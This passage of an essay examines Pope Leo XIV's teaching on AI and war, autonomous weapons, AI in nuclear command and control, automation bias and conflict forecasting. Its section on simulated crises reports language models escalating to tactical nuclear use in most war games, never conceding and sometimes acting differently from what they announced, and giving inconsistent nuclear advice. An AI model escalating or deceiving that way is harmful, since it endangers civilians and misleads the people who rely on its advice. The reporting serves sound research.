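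Defenders of deterrence can reasonably reply that no two nuclear powers have fought an all-out war since 1945, and that fear of retaliation may well be why. John XXIII's point weakens this reply but doesn't refute it. Eighty years without a nuclear war is about what one would expect if deterrence works, but it is also plausible if deterrence carries a small risk of accident every year and the world has been lucky.

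Leo's tone is harsher than the Catechism's, which states only "strong moral reservations" about deterrence (no. 2315), but it is not a break with recent popes. John Paul II told the United Nations in 1982 that deterrence could be morally acceptable for the time being, as a step towards disarmament. By 2017, Francis was condemning the mere possession of nuclear weapons.

A practical problem with a disarming peace is how the country that disarms first stays safe. Leo's means are diplomacy, mediation, international law and stronger supranational institutions. Like John XXIII, he holds that lasting peace requires mutual trust and cannot come from equal stocks of weapons. But he also complains that states increasingly violate hard-won treaties, which a cautious defence minister would cite as the reason to keep weapons. The message does not resolve this difficulty, and it leaves the principle of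 legitimate defence in place.

Leo XIV is blunter about military technology than Francis was. He says the military use of AI has worsened the tragedy of armed conflict, and that political and military leaders increasingly shirk responsibility as decisions about life and death are "delegated" to machines. He puts the word in quotation marks, perhaps because he thinks nobody can really hand over such a decision. He calls the practice a "destructive betrayal" of the humanist principles on which every civilisation depends, and blames large concentrations of private economic and financial interests for pushing states towards it.

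### The "spiral of annihilation"

Leo spoke about AI and war again on 14 May 2026 at La Sapienza University in Rome. No pope had visited since Benedict XVI cancelled a speech there in 2008 after staff and students protested, according to the Associated Press report *Pope Leo condemns use of AI warfare* (PBS NewsHour, 2026).

Most of the speech in the Holy See Press Office's *Pastoral Visit of the Holy Father Leo XIV to “La Sapienza” University* (2026) is about being young, and one paragraph is about war. Leo told the students that a distorted system reduces people to numbers, and that "we are a desire, not an algorithm". On war, he asked them not to call rearmament "defence" when it increases insecurity, takes money from schools and hospitals, and enriches elites who care nothing for the common good. He said people must monitor the development and use of AI, in civilian as well as military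 settings, so that it does not absolve humans of responsibility for their choices. In the line that made the news, he said that events in Ukraine, Gaza and the Palestinian territories, Lebanon and Iran show war and "new technologies" evolving together in an inhuman way, in a "spiral of annihilation".

According to the headline on the PBS page, AI warfare is causing the spiral. Leo's sentence is broader, since "new technologies" would include cheap drones and missiles that need no AI, and he did not say how much AI had contributed in any of the four places. He asked for study, research and investment to move in the opposite direction, a fairly pointed request because he was speaking at a university with engineering laboratories.

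### What Leo wrote in the encyclical

Leo presented *Magnifica humanitas* eleven days later, on 25 May. Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, took part in the launch. Fortune (2026) described the text as a call for robust regulation of AI and for developers to put the common good before profit. *Contra Pope Leo in Magnifica Humanitas, Just War Theory Is Not Outdated* (2026), a hostile review in Providence, estimates that about a fifth of the text concerns war and peace.

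Leo starts from the view, in no. 100, that AI is a valuable aid that requires attention, a phrase he repeated to the laureates. He does not treat the technology as evil in itself. The passages on war are much stricter. In no. 192, he writes that "just war" theory has too often been used to justify any kind of war and "is now outdated". He makes one exception, for "the right to self-defense in the strictest sense".

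Because the Church still considers some fighting legitimate, it also sets limits on how armies may use AI. No. 197 requires "the most rigorous ethical constraints" on developing and using AI in warfare. The American bishops' conference (USCCB) summarises the practical limits in No. 200. A human being must always be accountable, with a clear chain of responsibility. Nobody may hand lethal force over to automated processes, and it must stay under "self-aware, responsible human control". Nations must build a shared framework that curbs the arms race and protects civilians and infrastructure.

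Leo wants a person to control the force itself, in addition to someone being accountable for it. A country could satisfy the accountability rule on paper by naming a general to take the blame for whatever its autonomous weapons do. "Self-aware" suggests that the person in control understands that he or she is deciding to kill, which rules out some arrangements that keep a human nominally in charge. In April 2024, for example, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* that Israeli officers often spent about 20 seconds checking a target in Gaza suggested by a program called Lavender. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants and said its analysts examine targets independently. If Abraham's sources were right, Lavender was not an autonomous weapon, because a person approved each strike, but it is hard to see how a 20-second check could meet Leo's standard.

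Leo connects military AI to a wider worry about domination. In the National Catholic Register's *‘A Hopeful Document’*, the philosopher Steven Umbrello, who directs a technology ethics institute at the University of Turin, says the encyclical continues Francis's rejection of the "technocratic paradigm", which treats everything as an object to dominate. Umbrello also welcomes Leo's concern for the underpaid workers who label data for AI companies. Leo's apology for the Church's past complicity in slavery belongs to the same theme. *In AI encyclical, Pope Leo moves church’s needle on slavery, just war* includes the interpretation that the apology is a precaution, meant to spare a future pope from having to apologise because the Church failed to notice new forms of subjugation and colonialism that came with AI. Francis had told the G7 that a few nations dominate the use of AI partly because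 they have the best chips.

Leo inherited the ban on machines that kill and the suspicion of technological power from Francis. He gave both the authority of an encyclical, which outranks a speech to heads of government or a note by Vatican departments. He also added the word "outdated", which is the most contested of his own contributions.

### Is just-war theory outdated?

Before *Magnifica humanitas*, no pope had said so plainly that the theory was outdated, according to Aleteia, which noted that Leo, an Augustinian, was setting aside Augustine's own framework. Catholic peace campaigners were delighted. Pax Christi USA's *Pope Leo* (2026) called the sentence the most important one for Catholics who had debated the subject for decades.

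Winright (2024), in *Catholic Social Teaching on War and Peace*, traces a gradual movement from just war towards nonviolence, starting with the Second Vatican Council's 1965 call to evaluate war "with an entirely new attitude". The National Catholic Register's *Can Wars Still Be Just?* describes how successive popes made war harder to justify, and gives John Paul II's "No to war!" before the 2003 invasion of Iraq as an example. Francis wrote in 2020 that it had become very difficult to invoke the old criteria for a just war.

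This tension was already present in the *Compendium*, the Church's handbook of social teaching. It calls war "never an appropriate way" to settle disputes between nations (no. 497), but as Catholic Moral Theology's *The Promotion of Peace* points out, it also sets out when military force is permissible (no. 500).

Politics probably explains some of Leo's impatience. A writer in the Jesuit magazine America had read more than 100 articles and interviews that used just-war criteria to attack or defend the Trump administration's latest war. Vice President JD Vance and House Speaker Mike Johnson had brought up just-war theory after Leo said that God never sides with people who once used swords and now "launch bombs". The writer thought neither man attended to its principles.

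Critics reply that abuse of a standard is a reason to apply it properly. If politicians claim that an unnecessary war was a last resort, people can use the condition of last resort to show that they are wrong. Providence criticizes Leo for never engaging with the theological and moral foundations of the tradition, including those in the Catechism, and suggests that the encyclical is more political than theological. Word on Fire's *‘Magnifica Humanitas’ and the Just War Theory* objects that neither Leo nor Francis discusses the long scholarly debate about whether the theory still suits modern war. It also asks what replaces the theory, if AI in warfare must be subject to the most rigorous ethical constraints.

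One answer is that Leo never gave up the just war criteria. Catholic Moral Theology's *Is the Ethic Behind Just War Outdated?* observes that he uses them himself when he analyses new military technology, and the Catholic philosophers Gregory Reichberg and Edward Feser make the same observation. On this reading, Leo rejected a label that governments had overused and the habit of treating war as normal, but kept the criteria. The text gives some support for this. "Self-defense in the strictest sense" is close to the Catechism's "strict conditions for legitimate defense", and no. 200 protects civilians much as the principle of distinction does.

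Cardinal Michael Czerny, who heads the Vatican's department for human development, went further at the launch. He told reporters that "one cannot talk about just war", although a right to self-defence exists. These statements are compatible if "war" means something a government chooses and "defence" means resisting an attack. But a country under attack still has to decide whether it has any alternative to fighting and any hope of success. The limits in no. 200 concern how to fight, so a Catholic minister deciding whether to fight would still need something very like no. 2309, and the critics are right that Leo should have said so.

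Providence also questions Leo's authority to speak on AI. The Arms Control Association's *The Pope's Historic Encyclical* partly answers this by noting that the Church has brought AI executives and religious leaders together in the Minerva Dialogues for more than a decade. That makes Leo better informed than his critics allow, and who may decide to kill is a moral question in any case. But his claim that AI has made wars worse is an empirical one, and neither the peace message nor the Sapienza speech contains the evidence needed to check it.

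Silicon Valley took notice of the encyclical, while the American right said less than some had expected, according to *‘The Grand Humbling’*, a post in the newsletter Letters from Leo. Jack Dorsey, a founder of Twitter, shared the full text and answered one excerpt with "yes". Dean Ball, the organising author of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and now a critic of the administration, objected on religious rather than commercial grounds.

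### Should a machine ever decide to kill?

Francis's argument about conscience applies even to a machine that makes no mistakes. A program that could tell soldiers from farmers perfectly still could not understand what it means to end a life, so a person would die without anyone having judged that this death was necessary. Supporters of autonomous weapons point out that an artillery shell has no conscience either, but the gunner who aims it at a target does. Someone who releases an autonomous weapon may approve only an area and a period of time, and never learn whom it killed. The closest older weapon is the landmine, which most countries have banned.

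Accountability is a separate problem. Suppose a machine attacks a wedding party. The programmer wrote general code years earlier, the commander relied on the test results, and the operator never saw the target. Each of them might honestly deny being at fault. Supporters reply that the commander is responsible for releasing the weapon, as with any other, and that a court could punish the release of an unpredictable weapon as recklessness. That reply is less convincing if the system had passed every test and the commander had no reason to expect trouble. Francis told the G7 that even programmers can find it difficult to understand how the most complex algorithms reach their results. The state could still compensate the families, but no one would be guilty of a crime.

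Soldiers can also show mercy that the laws of war don't require. George Orwell, who fought in the Spanish Civil War, once had an enemy soldier in his sights who was running along a trench holding up his trousers with both hands. The man was a lawful target, but Orwell didn't fire because he could see him only as a fellow human being. A machine that followed the laws of war flawlessly would have shot him. Its designers could program it to spare certain people, such as anyone running away half-dressed, but an enemy who learned the rule could exploit it. The designers also could not list in advance everything that might move a soldier to pity.

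On the other side, Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, has argued since the 2000s that machines could eventually follow the laws of war better than soldiers do. A frightened soldier at a checkpoint may shoot a family because their car didn't slow down. A robot need not protect itself, so it could wait until it was certain, even at the risk of being destroyed. It would not seek revenge for a dead friend, and it could combine information from more sensors than a person can follow. Soldiers' failings are well documented. At My Lai in 1968, American troops murdered hundreds of Vietnamese villagers, and in a 2006 US Army survey in Iraq, fewer than half of the soldiers agreed that they should treat all non-combatants with dignity and respect.

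My Lai also supports the opposite conclusion. The killing there was deliberate, not an accident caused by fear, and an officer who wanted a massacre could have ordered obedient machines to carry it out. Hugh Thompson, an American helicopter pilot, landed between the troops and some of the villagers and got them out. He did what soldiers should do under no. 2313, and he could do it because he was there and was appalled.

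If autonomous weapons killed fewer civilians, the disagreement would become one of principle. A commenter under *Pope Leo’s first AI encyclical*, a discussion on the AI forum LessWrong, expected the Church to reject autonomous warfare even where it reduced suffering, as it rejects other practices that might do so. The commenter is probably right, because Francis's rule concerns who may take a life, and a lower error rate does not make a machine a moral agent. Anyone who judges actions only by their results will find this hard to accept, and the parents of a child at that checkpoint would take little comfort in knowing that a human had made the decision.

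The Church also has a reply about results, which follows from no. 99 of the Holy See's 2025 note. A weapon that makes fewer errors per attack can still kill more civilians if it makes attacking easier. In an invented example, human crews carry out 1,000 strikes and hit the wrong people in 10 percent of them, or 100 strikes. If autonomous weapons err only 4 percent of the time but their low cost tempts governments to carry out 3,000 strikes, the total is 120. Nobody knows the real numbers. A software fault also exists in every copy of the weapon at once, unlike one soldier's panicked mistake.

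Arkin has supported a moratorium until machines can meet the standard he hopes for, so the two sides are closer on present policy than on principle. Some of the benefit he describes may be possible without machines that choose to kill, which Francis ruled out. He did not rule out machines that prevent a shot. An army could fit a soldier's weapon with software that blocks a shot when it detects a child, and leave every decision to fire with the soldier. But the software could wrongly block a shot the soldier needed to survive, and armies may reject it for that reason.

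## How could AI make nuclear war more likely?

A nuclear war could still start by mistake under a rule that only people may decide to kill, because those people may have wrong information. Joseph Gerson worried most about this kind of miscalculation. AI could contribute by misleading the people in control or leaving them too little time to think.

### From the first signal to the launch order

Nuclear command and control begins with satellites that detect the heat of missile engines and ground radars that detect the missiles some minutes later. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes existing early-warning systems as semi-automated and says AI could improve how they process and verify information. But modern AI learns from examples, and there are no recordings of a large nuclear attack. Engineers have to train it on test launches and simulations instead, so it may fail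 when it encounters something they did not simulate. An enemy who understood the program could also send signals designed to hide an attack or imitate one.

Officers then judge what the signals mean by comparing them with other intelligence, such as whether the enemy's submarines have left port. AI can search far more of this material than a human staff, but it may also mistake a routine exercise for preparations to attack. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that AI throughout the command system may create "false confidence" in the information leaders see. Suppose a screen shows a 94 percent chance of attack, based on three sources. If two of them repeat the first, the leader has much less evidence than it appears, and may have no time to find out. NTI (2025), a report by an American nuclear security non-profit, similarly warns that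 keeping a human in the loop may be necessary but insufficient if AI makes that person's information unreliable.

Staff officers also prepare options for the leader. A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, could draft them in seconds and predict the enemy's response to each. It could also leave out the option of waiting, and a leader who sees three polished plans may not notice the omission.

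In the United States the president alone can order the use of nuclear weapons, and in India only a council under the prime minister can authorise it, according to Saalman's (2026) survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and one from a nearby submarine takes much less. Detecting and assessing an attack uses up part of that time, so a president might have ten minutes or less to decide how to respond. AI used in detection and assessment influences that decision even if it has no part in making it.

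Finally, the order has to reach the crews, who check that it is genuine. AI could route messages around damaged links or detect intruders in the network. If the AI failed, it could block a real message, including an order to stop, or let through a false one.

A government might also automate this step on purpose, to convince an enemy that retaliation is certain. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system called Perimeter for this, although a small crew in a bunker still had to act. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) argues that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) summarizes Schwartz and Horowitz's experimental work as showing that automated threats may be more credible because they reduce human control. Less human control would also make it harder to call off retaliation for an attack that never happened.

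### What nuclear states have adopted

There is no public evidence that any government lets AI decide on a nuclear launch, and most nuclear powers have promised to leave that decision to people. But the July assembly, which produced the Rome Declaration, warned that human control is eroding quickly (Diaz-Maurin and Mecklin, 2026, *AI for peace*). The evidence for this comes from the tasks surrounding the launch decision.

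Saalman compared official documents with technical, media and industry reports on the United States, China and India. The United States publishes the most. It has a strategy for using AI to design, manufacture and maintain its nuclear weapons, and its national laboratories use OpenAI's models. General Anthony Cotton, as head of US Strategic Command, testified in March 2025 that the command would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making", while keeping a human in the loop for everything critical to a president's decision. China appears to use AI in radars, early-warning platforms and bombers, and to guide the DF-26, a missile that can carry a nuclear or conventional warhead. India shows signs of using AI to manufacture nuclear-capable missiles, but its officials have refused to discuss the link between AI and nuclear weapons.

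Much of this information comes from the press and from companies with products to sell, so it is better evidence of where AI is being tried than of how much anyone relies on it. The Irregular Warfare Center describes ever faster AI systems in all nine nuclear-armed states, which is a broader claim than Saalman's survey can support.

The evidence is firmer for conventional war. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) describes the Maven Smart System, which combines sensor data to help American commanders find targets. US Central Command reportedly used it in the war against Iran to give commanders, within minutes, information that used to take hours or days. Iran had no nuclear weapons, but an equally fast attack on a country that has them could destroy radars or launchers that also serve its nuclear forces, and its leaders would have little time to work out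 whether the attacker meant to disarm them. Kimball's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* adds that the United States, China and Russia are modernising their arsenals at the same time, including with "more usable" tactical weapons for regional wars.

### Why most alarms would be false

Nuclear attacks are so rare that most alarms from even an excellent warning system would be false. Suppose, using invented figures, that the chance of an attack on a given day is 1 in 10 million, and that the system detects 99 percent of attacks and gives a false alarm on 1 day in 100,000.

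Over a billion days, attacks would occur on 100, and the system would detect 99 of them. It would also give about 10,000 false alarms, so about 1 percent of its alarms would be real.

This imaginary system is very good, with one false alarm in roughly 274 years. The real American system had two serious false alarms within seven months, one in November 1979 when a training scenario got into the live system and another in June 1980 when a computer chip failed.

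Changing one figure at a time shows which improvements matter.

| Change to the example | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|
| None | 1% |
| The system detects 99.9% of attacks | 1% |
| False alarms on 1 day in a million | 9% |
| A second, independent sensor confirms 99% of real alarms and 1% of false ones | 49% |
| A crisis raises the chance of attack to 1 in 10,000 per day | 91% |

Better detection hardly helps, because there are so few attacks to detect. The second sensor helps a great deal, but only if its errors are independent of the first sensor's. If the data from both sensors pass through the same AI model, an error in the model could make both wrong at the same time.

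In a crisis, officers have good reason to believe an alarm, yet about one in eleven would be false. Officers may also misjudge how serious the crisis is. Suppose an AI assessment tool convinces them that the daily risk of an attack is 1 in 10,000 when it is really 1 in 10 million. They will think an alarm has a 91 percent chance of being real when the chance is only about 1 percent.

### What doubt contributed in 1983

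On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet warning centre near Moscow when its computers reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Relations between the two countries were dangerously bad; three weeks earlier, a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board.

Petrov decided that the alarm was false. According to the Irregular Warfare Center, he called army headquarters and reported a malfunction instead of an attack. The satellites had registered sunlight reflecting off clouds as missiles.

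Petrov later gave several reasons for judging the alarm false. He expected a real first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, since five would leave the Soviet Union able to retaliate. He also knew that the satellite system was new and did not fully trust it, and the ground radars showed nothing. In effect, he considered how likely such an attack was in the first place, which the computer had not been built to do.

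If engineers gave a modern system a rule that five missiles are probably not an attack, an enemy who learned the rule could begin a war with five missiles. The next false alarm might also show three hundred, which the rule would not catch. Petrov's advantage was that he could use knowledge nobody had thought to program. A modern AI system might also have made it harder for him to doubt the warning, by presenting its mistake in a fluent summary with a high confidence score.

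Petrov could not launch anything himself, and the officers above him might have had the same doubts, so we can't know that he prevented a war. He also admitted he was far from certain that the alarm was false. But the incident shows that a person with the time and standing to reject a machine's warning can stop an error from going further.

### Do people question a machine's advice?

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy justifies. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested for it in 9,000 adults from nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. After five practice rounds, participants completed ten test rounds. In each, they saw a partly hidden aircraft for seven or ten seconds and decided whether it belonged to their own military or an enemy's. In most rounds, they then received advice from an AI algorithm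 or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was correct and whether the adviser had been thoroughly tested.

Participants changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. That figure includes rounds in which the adviser agreed with them, so they presumably changed it more often when the adviser disagreed. When the advice came from AI, the predicted rate of changing answers was 20 percent for people who knew least about AI, 25 percent for those who knew somewhat more, and 16 percent for those who knew most. A little knowledge of AI seems to make people trust it more, and further knowledge makes them more careful.

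Members of the public don't staff warning centres, so in May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared the results with those of 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier study. The cadets changed their answers around 40 percent less often. The paper gives two sets of rates, 14 against 23 percent in its tables and 6.5 against 11.6 percent in its text, but the relative difference is similar in both. The cadets were also nearly twice as likely to change their answer when the adviser was well tested as when it was still in testing, whereas the comparison group hardly distinguished between the two.

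Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the result, but skill at the task could also explain it. The cadets identified 77 percent of the practice aircraft correctly. The civilians identified 52 percent, little better than guessing, so they had more reason to take advice. The original study had already found that people who did well in practice changed their answers less.

Nuclear warning officers would not have the cadets' advantage, because nobody gets practice at recognising a real nuclear attack. They may also work with a system that has been right for years. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more errors of this kind when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. But an officer who believes millions of lives are at stake may be more careful than someone looking at pictures of aircraft for bonus points.

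Accidents have happened both when crews relied too much on machines and when they wrongly overruled them. In 2003, faulty automated tracking and identification in American Patriot missile systems contributed to two accidents that killed three people, and crews had got used to relying on the automatic settings. In 1988, the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's computer had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Simply telling officers to distrust machines would therefore be bad training.

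### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have also tested the kind of model that might draft options for a leader. In an early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had language models run invented countries. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly and without a clear pattern. Some got into arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

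Those models are now old. Payne, who works at King's College London, tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash in 21 games. In each game, two models, or two copies of the same model, led rival nuclear powers. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each side announced what it would do before it chose an action, and the action could differ from the announcement. The software occasionally replaced an action with a more violent one to simulate an accident.

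Claude reached at least tactical nuclear use, meaning nuclear weapons on the battlefield, in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice. The main text attributes both GPT-5.2 cases to the accident rule, though some footnotes describe all-out war as the model's own choice. No model made a concession, even when losing badly. Nuclear moves were also poor threats, since the opponent de-escalated after only 25 percent of them.

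GPT-5.2 reached the tactical level in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. The games with deadlines used different scenarios, so time pressure may not be the whole explanation. The result is still worrying, because a leader who has just received a missile warning has only minutes to decide. A model that seemed cautious in tests without deadlines might give that leader very different advice.

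*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models with single questions instead of games. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and the team varied which country the model was advising and how the situation was described. Eight American and Chinese models answered every version five times, giving about 380,000 answers.

In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2 percent of the time. Nuclear threats were more common, at 8 to 22 percent of answers, depending on the model. The models chose nuclear threats or use in 31 percent of answers when they advised North Korea and 10 percent when they advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this difference bias, because countries have different nuclear doctrines.

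The models were also inconsistent. All five answers to the same escalation question agreed only 43 percent of the time. For 24 percent of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked once would see only one answer and not know that the next might be the opposite. Consistency does not guarantee restraint either, since the most consistent model, Gemini, also recommended nuclear use most often.

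Payne's models used nuclear weapons in most games, while Jensen's hardly ever recommended using them. Part of the difference is that a game gives a model many chances to use them. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, and a 2 percent chance of nuclear use per turn would lead to nuclear use in about 28 percent of 16-turn games. The rest of the difference probably comes from the setting. Payne's models faced an opponent who was also escalating, some played leaders described as tolerant of risk, and every game ended with a winner.

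These simulations can't show how likely a real government is to use nuclear weapons. No real cities were at risk, and no general could refuse the models' orders. The models' choices may also partly reflect stories about war in their training data. Jensen's team had no human answers for comparison, so its results can't establish whether the models are more reckless than a human staff. However, the team cites an earlier comparison, using a simulated US–China crisis without nuclear options, which found that models could be more aggressive than national-security experts.

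The simulations can show whether a model's advice stays the same when it should, and so far it often doesn't. This inconsistency is a good reason to keep these models away from urgent decisions, even if a tired human adviser might also give different answers on different days. Companies have since released newer models, which may do better or worse, and a military version with its own instructions and data would need separate tests.

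### Missiles that an enemy might find

AI could also make nuclear war more likely without being part of the command system. Nuclear deterrence depends on a country's ability to retaliate after an attack, known as second-strike capability. Countries protect this ability by hiding some of their weapons on submarines or on trucks that move around, and AI is good at searching satellite images and sonar recordings for hidden weapons.

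Suppose a country has 100 mobile missiles. If an enemy can find and destroy 80, the remaining 20 are still a terrible threat. If the enemy can destroy 99, missile defences might stop the last one. The country doesn't know how many the enemy can destroy, and it may assume the worst.

Saalman describes a 2018 report from Tsinghua University in Beijing that makes this argument. According to the report, AI only has to weaken confidence in a country's ability to retaliate, not destroy the ability itself. The report describes Chinese and Russian concern that the United States will learn to track mobile launchers, and warns of growing pressure to strike first. It also says an arms race could lead countries to deploy unsafe AI systems.

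Americans have similar fears about their submarines. A 2024 report from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, warned that AI and better sensors could expose the submarines, and suggested exploring truck-mounted missiles as a supplement. The Chinese authors feared that AI would find this same kind of weapon.

A country that expects to lose its missiles in the first half-hour of a war may plan to launch them on warning, before the enemy's missiles arrive. This makes false alarms much more dangerous, because its leaders can't wait to see whether anything explodes. An American AI program that accurately located Chinese or Russian missiles could therefore make a false alarm in those countries more likely to end in war, even if their own warning systems used no AI.

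The danger is easy to overstate, because an attacker would have to find almost every weapon at nearly the same moment, and one missed submarine can carry enough warheads to destroy many cities. Defenders can also use decoys, strengthen their missile silos or interfere with the enemy's sensors. But a government could still panic over a capability it wrongly believes its enemy has.

### Small states and armed groups

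Gerson also warned that AI could help small states and armed groups build nuclear weapons, or provoke a war between countries that already have them.

American officials have worried that advanced AI models could make it easier for non-experts to design or acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. For nuclear weapons, the main obstacle is getting enriched uranium or plutonium, rather than knowledge. Governments guard these materials closely, and making them takes large industrial plants. AI could help a small state that already has such plants solve engineering problems faster, but an armed group without the materials could not build a bomb even with AI's help.

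Provoking a war looks easier, because it requires only deception. In December 2016 Pakistan's defence minister read an invented news story in which Israel threatened his country with nuclear attack. He replied on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. The story was crude and nothing came of it. With AI, a small group could produce fake videos of a president, forged military messages and thousands of supposed eyewitness reports during a real crisis. The group could also use AI to look for weaknesses in the networks that carry warning data.

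Such an attack would still have to deceive professionals who have their own satellites and telephone lines to the other side. It would be most dangerous during a false alarm, when officers are looking for confirmation and a convincing fake could provide it.

### Could AI make nuclear war less likely?

Some experts expect AI to help reduce the risk of nuclear war. The Tsinghua report, despite its concern about mobile missiles, also says that better reconnaissance could give leaders more credible information about countries they don't trust. A Chinese academic argued in 2022 that AI could make early warning more reliable and so reduce misjudgement. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), which records a discussion among American experts, also covers ways to use AI to reduce nuclear risks.

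The case is plausible, since a program that recognised sunlight on clouds would have spared Petrov his decision. But even if AI cut false alarms tenfold, about nine in ten of the remaining alarms in the invented example would still be false, and people might be more willing to believe them because the system had become so reliable.

AI could also slow a crisis down. If it cuts the time needed to analyse a warning from eight minutes to two, a president gains six minutes to telephone the other side or wait for radar data. But the armed forces could use those six minutes to launch sooner, and General Cotton used the word "accelerate". For AI to slow a crisis down, governments would have to decide in advance to give the time saved to the person making the decision, and train for it.

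The Heritage Foundation's *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* proposes instead that the Pentagon use language models to understand how a conflict might escalate. This is more sensible than the experiments might suggest, provided it happens in peacetime. Planners with weeks to spare can ask a model the same question a hundred times and study the strangest answers, so inconsistency does little harm and may even be useful. The practice would become dangerous if officers who had found the tool helpful in planning later turned to it during a real alert.

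AI is probably safest in early warning as an independent check that can cast doubt on an alarm but can't raise one. It would sometimes cast doubt on a real attack, delaying the response. A country with well-hidden submarines could accept that risk because it could still retaliate hours later. A country with a few missiles that an enemy might find would see the delay as a threat to its survival.

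## Can AI help to make peace?

AI can help people to forecast violence, monitor a ceasefire, consult a population and draft a text that opponents will accept. These uses lend some support to Leo's hope that AI may become "an instrument of peace". There is decent evidence that the tools can do some of these jobs and thin evidence for others, but nobody has shown that any of them has prevented or ended an armed conflict.

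### Forecasting violence

The Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) and Uppsala University run the best-known public forecasting system, the Violence and Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS). Every month it forecasts, up to three years ahead, how many people will die in fighting that involves at least one government. The forecasts cover whole countries and, in Africa and the Middle East, squares of land about 55 kilometres across. The models learn from records of past violence and data on the economy, climate, geography and political institutions.

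Other systems also use news articles. In *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention*, Mueller and Rauh (2021) used more than four million newspaper articles on over 190 countries. Their software sorts the articles into topics and tracks each topic's share of the coverage. More coverage of trade or business is associated with lower risk, and coverage of some topics shrinks before violence breaks out, so the software can detect a higher risk even if no journalist has written about a coming war.

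For 2026, PRIO forecast 28,300 battle deaths in Ukraine, 7,700 in Israel and the Palestinian territories, and 4,300 in Sudan. It also noted that VIEWS had correctly predicted seven of the ten deadliest countries in 2024 and six in 2023. That is a fairly easy test, because most big wars continue from one year to the next, so copying the previous year's list would probably work well too. In May 2026 Leo named Ukraine, Gaza, Lebanon and Iran, but neither Lebanon nor Iran is among the ten countries forecast to be deadliest that year.

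A harder test is whether the forecast probabilities are right. Hegre, Vesco and colleagues (2024) set this test for 13 research teams in *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge*. Each team had to give a range of possible death tolls with a probability for each. The main score, the continuous ranked probability score, squares the gap between the forecast probabilities and what happened, then adds up the results over all possible death tolls. Lower is better, and if the forecast is a single number, the score is the size of the error.

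Suppose 100 districts each have a 1 percent risk of a massacre that kills 120 people, and one massacre happens.

| Forecast for every district | Score in a quiet district | Score in the district with the massacre | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deaths | 0 | 120 | 1.20 |
| 1.2 deaths | 1.2 | 118.8 | 2.38 |
| 99% chance of none, 1% chance of 120 | 0.01 | 117.6 | 1.19 |

The forecast of 1.2 deaths is the correct average, but it scores worst because no district ever has 1.2 deaths. The true probabilities score best, but only 1 percent better than always predicting peace, which would never warn anyone. Real data are just as lopsided. *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues, 2025) found deaths in fewer than 0.4 percent of the squares in an average month, and used simulated data to show that tiny differences in score can reflect large differences in quality.

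In February 2025, partway through the challenge, a benchmark called Conflictology led both rankings, according to PRIO. It uses each country's death tolls from the past twelve months as the range of possible future tolls. More complex models may still improve forecasts. Entries from Mittermaier's team ranked close behind Conflictology in forecasts for small areas. The team reports beating benchmarks of this kind up to a year ahead, most clearly in countries that already had some violence.

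Conflictology cannot predict a new war, because after twelve peaceful months it forecasts zero deaths with complete certainty. Sophisticated models also predict new wars poorly. Mueller and Rauh, who count any month with a battle death as conflict, found that the risk of renewed violence is close to 40 percent a month just after fighting stops, 0.5 percent after two years and about 0.2 percent after ten. Almost 90 percent of outbreaks happen within two years of the last one, so a model can look impressive by warning about places that diplomats already worry about.

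In a country that has had ten years of peace, a warning that correctly multiplies the risk of violence breaking out by ten raises the monthly risk to only 2 percent, so 49 out of 50 such warnings would come before a peaceful month. Most nuclear alarms are false for the same reason. There are also few outbreaks to learn from, and very similar countries often turn out differently. Poverty and weak institutions change too slowly to show when violence will start, so, as Mittermaier and colleagues point out, current systems are much better at finding places at risk than at predicting the timing.

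Forecasts of existing wars can be too broad as well. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) gives an example from the Kenya–Somalia border in the first half of 2023. VIEWS predicted more than seven deaths in 19 squares, and a rival model that looks for similar past sequences predicted this in eight. That happened in seven squares. An aid agency that prepared for trouble in all 19 would have spread its staff thinly.

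Researchers have begun testing language models on the same kind of problem. In *What Drives LLM Self-Reflection?* (2026), the models read 60 days of evidence and predicted whether deaths over the next two weeks would rise more than 30 percent above the recent level. The main test used 310 cases from Sudan, Ethiopia, Somalia, Myanmar and Ukraine, which were all already at war. Violence escalated in 21 percent of the cases, so a program that always answered "no" would be right 79 percent of the time.

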